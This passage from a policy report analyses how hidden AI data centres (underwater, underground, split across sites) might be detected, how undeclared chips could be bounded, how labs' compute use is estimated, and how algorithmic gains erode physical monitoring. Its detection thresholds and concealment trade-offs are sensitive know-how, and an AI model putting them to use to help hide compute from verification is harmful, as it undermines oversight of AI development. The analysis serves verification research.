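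Existing underwater data centers are small. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a 240 kW capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan, and its newer, partly submerged facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. The site would cover roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

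Seawater makes the cooling easy and also removes most of the thermal evidence. The warming that a satellite could look for is roughly:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × mixing depth)

In a calm lake, where water moves past a 300-meter-wide site at 5 millimeters per second, 150 MW of heat would warm a 35-meter column by about 0.7 °C. In summer, when the heat may stay in the top 10 meters, the rise would be about 2.4 °C, which a thermal satellite might detect. Currents in open coastal water are usually faster than 0.17 meters per second. At that speed, even 200 MW from a very compact site would warm the surface layer by no more than 0.3 °C, which is no larger than the sea surface's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

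Satellites have tracked warm water from a nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images may not help much. Teague and colleagues point out that it measures mid-wave infrared, while satellites that measure sea temperature accurately compare two longer wavelengths to correct for water vapor in the air. This doesn't rule out HotSat-2, because a searcher needs only the contrast between neighboring patches of sea, but that contrast would usually be too small to detect.

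Sound travels farther than heat. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the site's total noise at 127 to 147 decibels, measured at one meter. In shallow water, the level falls by about 15 × log10(distance in meters) decibels. A sensor that needs at least 75 decibels could detect a 137-decibel site from about 14 kilometers away, and Teague and colleagues regard 5 to 20 kilometers as a realistic range. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so the sensors would probably have to be inside them.

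A hum alone would not identify its source, because ships, offshore platforms and pumping stations produce sound at the same frequencies, and a single offshore wind turbine can be louder than the whole data center. To confirm a suspicion, the searcher would need to send an underwater vehicle with sonar, which the coastal state would probably notice. An agreement could solve this by giving each side the right to place sensors or survey the seabed.

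Construction is much easier to observe. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure-resistant hulls, and satellites can photograph the shipyards. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables this site would need. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can detect a ship whose transponder is off. These methods would miss a cable laid before anyone was watching.

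Repairs could also expose the site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Many interruptions need no repair, and less than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed in two years. But the optical links between servers also fail, and fixing them often means unplugging or cleaning a part by hand. Teague and colleagues expect ships to have to visit regularly, and satellites could see those ships.

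They conclude that a state is unlikely to hide a training site on the seabed, because building there would be very expensive and slow, and would still risk detection during construction. They consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely.

### Data centers underground

Builders can dig an underground data center with the same equipment as any mine or tunnel project, and staff can reach it for repairs. Its roof and servers are hidden, but it still needs a power supply and a way to release heat. A site of 100,000 H100s would have to remove about 150 MW of heat, which takes about 63 liters of water per second by evaporation, or about 15,000 kilograms of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C. The site would therefore need large vents or cooling equipment at the surface, or a river or lake to take the heat.

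Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from underground machinery. Such sensors have to be near the site, so they can be used to check a suspected location but not to search a whole country.

It is easy to find reasons to suspect a site. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* proposes that a military complex in southwest Beijing could contain a secret AI data center, arguing that its size, security and military purpose would all suit a secret program. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and the *Financial Times* reported signs of underground construction.

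The complex could hide a data center, but these features are only weak evidence that it does. A military command center would have the same size, security and underground rooms, and no public evidence points to large-scale AI computing there. Better evidence would be a power supply or heat outlets much larger than a command center needs. If a new substation could deliver 200 MW, for example, the hypothesis would deserve much more attention.

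### How much compute could be undeclared

A hidden site can only use chips that have been made, so sales records can be used to estimate its maximum size. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 4.5 million had no named corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and they use that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

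A million H100e in one place would match the Abilene campus, which is clearly visible from orbit. The bound is more useful as a limit on the total across many sites, such as ten with 100,000 H100e each or a hundred with 10,000 each. The limit is loose, because the world's stock has roughly doubled since 2025 and the same unaccounted share would now be about two million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, so a government that wanted a secret site could take chips from a company whose purchases are fully on record.

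The most detailed public estimate, which allows for that kind of diversion, is that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It comes from a scenario in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which recommends an agreement between the two countries to slow AI development. *Introducing Plan A* explains how they would account for each other's chips. They would first take joint control of new production, then locate existing chips, and finally move those chips to sites that both sides can audit. Most existing chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the two countries would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

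A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, assuming that both governments act competently and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. Before allowing for the chance of later discovery, the median is about 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million projected in the scenario for the start of 2029. One branch of the scenario includes a smaller secret project of about 500,000 H100e.

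*Introducing Plan A* says the United States could be confident of locating at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, but this headline figure seems to mix two different shares. The missing 1.5 percent is almost the same as the top of the supplement's interval, 1.4 percent, which is a share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China. If that share stayed the same, 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be 14 percent of China's, and the United States could be confident of locating only 86 percent of China's compute.

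Even the median would be hard to keep out of sight. With Rubin chips, 1.5 million H100e would need about 530 MW, or 53 sites of 10 MW each. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that a searcher would find at least one is:

1 − 0.95^53 = 93 percent

The 5 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why splitting a project across many small sites doesn't necessarily make it safer for the owner. With Huawei chips at Horinger's ratio, the same compute would need more than 3 GW, or about 310 such sites.

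Dividing the chips also makes them less useful for a large training run. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralized run reached only about 0.1 percent of a leading model's scale. A state could do better by connecting its sites with fast private networks, as cloud companies already do with neighboring campuses. It could also run many separate experiments, which need much less communication between sites.

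A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project at over 70 percent. The critic also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project with 1.5 million H100e would need about 300,000 replacements a year, and joint control of chip production is meant to cut off that supply. The critic doubted that either government would cheat, since both would have signed the agreement out of fear of AI. Another commenter replied that each country could still gain power by cheating, even if it thought AI was very dangerous.

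Some commenters would rather limit chips than algorithms. The commenter who expected spies to succeed proposed destroying chip factories and many existing chips. Because factories are large, this would be easier to verify than a rule about research. A member of the project answered that it would make any failure to detect hidden chips more serious. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage while the world has hundreds of millions, but it might be decisive if most of those were destroyed.

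### Remote sensing in proposed agreements

Whether a missed site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The table below shows how long a site of each size would take to reach those limits at a third of peak speed.

| Limit | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
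|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 hours | 42 hours | 18 days | 6 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 42 hours | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6 months | 5 years | 48 years | 480 years |

If image searches reliably find sites of 10,000 H100e, they could do much to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a smaller site would take more than five years to exceed it. Image searches would be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a site of 1,000 H100e, which looks like a hospital from above, could exceed it in under three weeks. The strictest proposal would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is far too small for any satellite to find. The limits would fall over time as compute needs fall.

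Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power use. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, whereas aircraft need access to airspace and power records have to come from a cooperative utility. Koopmanschap and Barten would use satellites as a first filter for sites of 10,000 H100e or more, then confirm the findings with other evidence. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the limit is lowered, because inspectors can monitor each known chip individually at any limit.

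Most of the proposals therefore give chip records at least as large a role as images. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a small number of inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. The search for undeclared sites would then have to cover only the chips that existed before the agreement began.

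Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists up to a hundred measures. Those for finding hidden sites include satellites, power monitoring, intercepted communications, whistleblower protections and tracking where AI researchers work. Baker, Heim and colleagues (2025) find that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent approaches. They consider AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. A site with a few thousand H100s would be below 10 MW, so satellite images alone could not be enough to verify compliance with the rules they have in mind.

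*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. It also warns that nobody has yet established how well some of the newer hardware-based methods work in practice. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, and concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that many agreements are verifiable without speculative technology. That conclusion is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts if an agreement covers only very large projects, but not if enforcing it requires finding a container with 100 chips.

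A country can also search without any agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. Their satellites and intercepts might detect smaller sites, but outsiders would have trouble judging the results. A government that accused another of hiding a site might also have to reveal how it knew.

Six of the eight proposals would let one side demand an inspection of a suspected site. The number of false alarms would matter most for these inspections. Inspectors could visit all 93 addresses on the filtered list from the earlier example within a year or two, but not the 10,094 that the image classifier flagged. Few governments would let a rival inspect thousands of factories and hospitals because of their rooftop equipment.

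## Working out who uses the compute and for what

Finding a site and sizing it correctly doesn't reveal which company uses the chips, or how that company divides them among training, experiments and inference. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis is one of the world's best-documented data centers, and observers know a lot about its substations and turbines. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic, a change of user that required no new fans or transformers for observers to spot. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the deal also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

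### Tracing chips to a user

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the permits and grid filings for their sites usually carry another company's name. Announcements of cloud contracts partly show who will use the compute, but they tend to give a sum of money or a number of gigawatts, not an address. Much of the contracted capacity may also be years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as showing roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which the commitments would last about 20 years.

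A supplier's accounts can show how much of a contract has started. In 2025, Meta agreed to rent computing from CoreWeave for $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers provided 45 and 20 percent of that, and no other customer provided more than 10 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the two as almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's average rate.

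Sometimes the wording of a filing identifies a user. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that bought a meaningful amount of computing from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words, so it is very likely that company.

Direct disclosure is better evidence, but it is rare. OpenAI has reported a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, assuming that its suppliers bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI also assumes that OpenAI's figures refer to IT power rather than facility power, which it considers 90 percent likely.

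Cloud bills provide a second route:

H100e in use = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that paid for 209,000 H100e. The same method gives OpenAI 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the result from its power figures. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. The spending method requires converting a yearly bill into a rate for a single date, which is hard when the bill more than doubles in a year.

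The main evidence for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. The newsletter article *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reported that OpenAI was using its lead as a selling point, which gave it a reason to understate Anthropic's compute. But the other evidence suggests that the figure, if wrong, is too high. The memo gave Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

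Tracking individual sites helps here. Amazon's New Carlisle campus held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the press has widely reported that Amazon built it for Anthropic. The Mississippi campus held about 200,000 more, though it is less certain that Anthropic was the only user. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is plausible. This check works only because reporters had already identified the customer.

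Labs inside larger companies are harder to separate from their parents. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, accounts for some of that half, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through the cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest:

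0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, so DeepMind's share comes to nearly 1.6 million. The two percentages are guesses, and the true share could be from a third to two thirds. The share used by Meta's AI lab is also hard to estimate, because the systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram use perhaps half of Meta's chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

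| Lab | H100e in use | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
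| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Its own large sites |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers that it used itself at the time. Now that it rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, its own compute is harder to infer from those sites.

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation. Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image and video generators and scientific models probably used much of the rest. An analyst who finds a large site with no known tenant therefore shouldn't assume that a leading lab is using it.

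### Chinese companies that rent abroad

A data center's location is a poor guide to its users' nationality. In 2025, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but they generally didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data center there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips and 3.5 MW of IT power. The newspaper also reported that an Indonesian telecom company bought 32 racks of GB200s that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use. Those racks hold 2,304 chips, or about 5,800 H100e. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance,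 were also training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

In cases like these, the building, permits and customs records can be in order and still mislead an analyst about which country the user is from. The Malaysian and Indonesian rentals would each fit in a small part of an ordinary cloud facility. Reporting on contracts and people revealed them.

Renting compute across borders also affects national totals. The estimate that about a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China counts chips by location, so it leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures also leave this out. Chinese developers must therefore have more compute available than either figure suggests, but there is no good public count of how much more.

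### How labs divide their compute

Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies divide their compute comes from spending figures rather than observation of the sites. Epoch AI used reports in *The Information* and the *New York Times* to piece together OpenAI's 2024 compute budget, which totaled about $7 billion. Aigazine's summary of the breakdown gives $2 billion for inference and $5 billion for research and development (R&D). The final training run of GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, and those of the other released models cost about $80 million combined. Nearly all the rest of the R&D money, $4.5 billion, paid for basic research, experiments and unreleased models.

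The runs that produced OpenAI's public models therefore took about a tenth of its R&D compute spending and 7 percent of the whole budget. Their share of the calculations was probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI points out that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a carefully optimized final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Final runs were also a small part of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

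Newer figures cover the split between R&D and inference:

| Company and period | Total | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7 billion | 71% | 29% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most | Under a third |

The 2026 figures are the strongest because they come from Anthropic's stock market filing, as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The 2025 split for Anthropic is less direct. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion for R&D from a press report and calculated the $2.7 billion for inference from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and its reported gross margin of 40 percent. The apparent fall in the inference share may therefore be partly a change in accounting, especially since a real fall would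 be surprising while Anthropic's sales were growing so quickly.

Even the filing's figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter than it spent on compute in the whole first half, and nobody outside the company knows whether the extra went to serving customers or to research.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its R&D compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants outside evaluators with access to its systems to monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6 percent of R&D compute and research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12 percent. One week is a small sample for a lab whose largest jobs can run for months.

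None of these splits applies to an individual site. A company that spends half its money on inference might devote one campus entirely to training and another to serving customers, or switch the same chips from one to the other overnight. Rapid power readings might distinguish training from inference, but outsiders rarely have them.

### Estimating one training run

Outsiders who want to know how much compute went into a particular model usually multiply four numbers:

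Training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. They lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 H100s for 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed:

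1. Combined peak speed: 30,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 = 2.97 × 10^19 FLOP per second
2. Speed achieved: 2.97 × 10^19 × 0.4 = 1.19 × 10^19 FLOP per second
3. Duration: 90 × 86,400 = 7.78 million seconds
4. Training compute: 1.19 × 10^19 × 7.78 × 10^6 = 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

An outsider rarely knows any of these inputs exactly. The company may have used only part of a campus, and the gap between two model releases indicates only roughly how long the training took. In the table, one input changes at a time.

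| Input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Result (× 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 6.2 to 12.3 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit | 9.2 or 18.5 |
| Utilization | 40% | 30 to 50% | 6.9 to 11.5 |
| Days | 90 | 60 to 120 | 6.2 to 12.3 |
| All four | | All lowest or all highest | 3.1 to 41 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 13, but the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the ranges for chips, utilization and days are 90 percent intervals and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.7 either way. Assuming the wrong arithmetic causes an error that doesn't average out in this way. It alone puts the estimate off by a factor of two, and by more on newer hardware, since Nvidia's Rubin is reportedly 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

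The formula is fairly accurate when the company has disclosed the inputs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s and reported utilization of around 40 percent. It also counted interruptions to training over a 54-day period, and an observer who took that period as the length of the run would estimate 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a fifth lower than Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25, mainly because the 54 days were only part of the training.

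When the chips are unknown, outsiders can start from the model instead:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses for each piece of text. Tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, matching Meta's figure. Most leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to guess a model's size from its price and speed.

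### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to check their estimates of the models' training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

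backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many of the models used "considerably less". According to the same post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. Outsiders therefore can't explain the gap by supposing that Anthropic counted only the first stage.

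The disclosure gives an upper limit for most of the models but no figure for each one. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the discussion, notes that it is consistent with totals above that limit for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. This is an inference from the word "most", and Anthropic has not said so.

Nesov had published an estimate of his own, which makes it possible to see where one outsider may have gone wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least three times the ceiling if they are among the models it covers. After the disclosure, he revised his inputs:

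| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov had worked out the model's size from the cost of running it, assuming that Anthropic's chips achieved 60 to 70 percent of their potential when serving customers. If they achieve only about 40 percent, each token costs more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. An error in size counts twice, because he also assumed that a larger model learns from proportionally more text. He now also thinks that Anthropic probably trained in 16-bit arithmetic, not 8-bit. All this is plausible, but he chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure, so their fit is no evidence that they are right.

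Extrapolation is another likely cause. Epoch AI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year, but it had little data on closed models after early 2025. If compute grew fourfold each year from Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, a leading model in mid-2026 would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But there were already signs that the trend could break. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its R&D compute budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

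Outsiders may also have read too much into the size of Anthropic's fleet, since its compute spending could double without any single training run getting larger. Under the example's assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.6 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

It is also unclear what counts as a model's training compute. Nesov suspects that some Claude models continue the training of an earlier model or learn from a larger model's output. An outsider might include the earlier or larger model's compute in the total, while the developer might count only the new training. Whether Anthropic's figure includes this compute could greatly affect the comparison.

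The disclosure also makes it less certain that leading models are trained at the largest campuses. At the example's utilization, 10,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. They would draw 10 to 15 MW, about a hundredth of the power of the largest campuses, and might occupy one rented hall in a building shared with other customers.

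## What stays visible when progress comes from better algorithms

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than one rented hall can supply in a year. If a lab can keep improving its models at that scale, outsiders could measure every new campus correctly and still miss much of the progress. In the extreme case, progress would come from software alone, with no new chips.

Real companies combine this with other ways of getting ahead. The table separates three of them and shows how each would affect the evidence from the earlier steps.

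| Evidence | New construction | Existing compute moved from customers to research | Better algorithms on unchanged compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings, substations and cooling | No change | No change |
| Thermal images | More equipment turns warm | Little change | Little change |
| Rapid power readings | A new load appears | The rhythm may shift toward training | No reliable change |
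| Grid filings and permits | New requests, often years ahead | No change | No change |
| Chip sales | Rise | No change | No change |
| Company accounts | Capital spending or cloud bills rise | Research takes a larger share of compute costs | Little change |
| Released models' scores | Rise after a delay | Rise after a delay | Rise after a delay |

Moving compute from customers to research leaves few physical traces, but the gain is limited. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on inference, so turning away every customer would have doubled its research compute. Anthropic spent under a third on inference in the first half of 2026, so the same step would have added at most 50 percent to its research compute.

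A fast power meter might detect part of the switch, because power use has a stronger periodic pattern during training than during inference. But a lab whose AI agents do its research also runs a lot of inference, and the agents' load may look the same as customers'.

Existing chips can also become able to run more agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A count of H100e would not capture the remaining factor of about 1.8. Some of that factor may come from hardware features that H100e doesn't measure, such as memory, and the rest from software.

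### How fast algorithms are improving

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure over several years, because leading models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, or standard test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed the models and benchmarks on one scale, using this formula:

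Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues then split each model's capability into a part due to compute and a part due to algorithms:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality

They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used a single training recipe at several sizes, so differences within it come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, algorithmic quality rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

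Yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

So a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute a year later. The uncertainty is very large, mainly because k differs between families. The original Llama models give a fivefold gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

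The sixfold figure can be checked against growth in training compute. Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total, and subtracting the gain from better algorithms leaves about 0.25 for compute. With the same k, that implies training compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which fits Epoch AI's separate finding of four to five. The check is only partly independent, because both estimates use Epoch AI's data on models.

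Newer figures are mostly guesses. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 save a factor of about three. His guess covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later.

### How much of the growth physical evidence misses

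Compute at the largest site has grown about 3.3 times a year. If algorithms made each unit of compute six times as useful over the same year, the combined growth would be about twentyfold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a log scale:

Algorithms' share = ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 3.3) = 60 percent

By this measure, an observer who tracked the largest site perfectly would see only 40 percent of the growth. The same yearly gain can be compared with the error in sizing a site, since Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4:

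Time for algorithms to gain a factor of 1.4 = ln 1.4 ÷ ln 6 = 0.19 years, or about ten weeks

| Yearly efficiency gain | Algorithms' share of combined growth | Time to gain a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Never |
| 3 times | 48% | 16 weeks |
| 6 times | 60% | 10 weeks |
| 9 times | 65% | 8 weeks |
| 50 times | 77% | 4 weeks |

Being ten weeks out of date on training methods would make an analyst misjudge what a campus could do by about as much as getting its power wrong by a factor of 1.4. The error from not knowing a lab's algorithms also grows from year to year, while the sizing error stays the same.

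The 60 percent share is only an illustration. It combines the growth of the largest site with the efficiency of training, although most leading models don't need the largest site. That growth rate is also uncertain. Even if the sixfold figure were exact, the range from Epoch AI's simulations would put the share between 52 and 68 percent. Multiplying the two factors also treats them as separate causes, but labs use compute to find better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow if construction stopped.

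### What a site at the detection floor could train

Image searches have reliably found data centers above 10 MW, which is about 10,000 H100e with Nvidia's H100 chips. At a third of peak speed, a site of that size would need this long for a run of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 3) = 15.2 million seconds, or 175 days

Anthropic gave that as the ceiling for most of its 2026 models, so a site near the detection floor could already do the final training of a leading model in about six months. The next table shows what would happen if the compute needed for that level of capability then fell by a factor of six each year.

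| | Compute needed | Time on 10,000 H100e | Size of a site that needs 175 days | Power with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 175 days | 10,000 H100e | 10 MW |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 1,700 H100e | 1.7 MW |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 days | 280 H100e | 0.3 MW |

After two years, the site would fit in a few shipping containers. More efficient chips would shrink it further.

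But a secret project would need compute for experiments as well as the final run. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a group that had to do all its own experiments would need nearly five years on 10,000 H100e. It could finish much faster using published or stolen methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their innovations secret, which would slow smaller developers but not stop them, as long as some progress still spreads.

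This matters for Plan A, the agreement proposed alongside *AI 2040*, which would make algorithmic progress public. According to backslashN, publishing it was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the new methods. backslashN worries that unmonitored compute may soon be enough to use them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Fable 5.0 is a harder target than most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but a 10 MW site could do about 10^26 FLOP in six months.

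Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions such as research bans could slow the fall in compute requirements. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has recommended applying rules for large developers to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its earlier threshold.

### The case for rapid progress on existing chips

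AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI. If they did all of it, better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, say this feedback could speed up progress. In its strongest form, a software-only intelligence explosion, capability rises very quickly while the number of chips barely changes.

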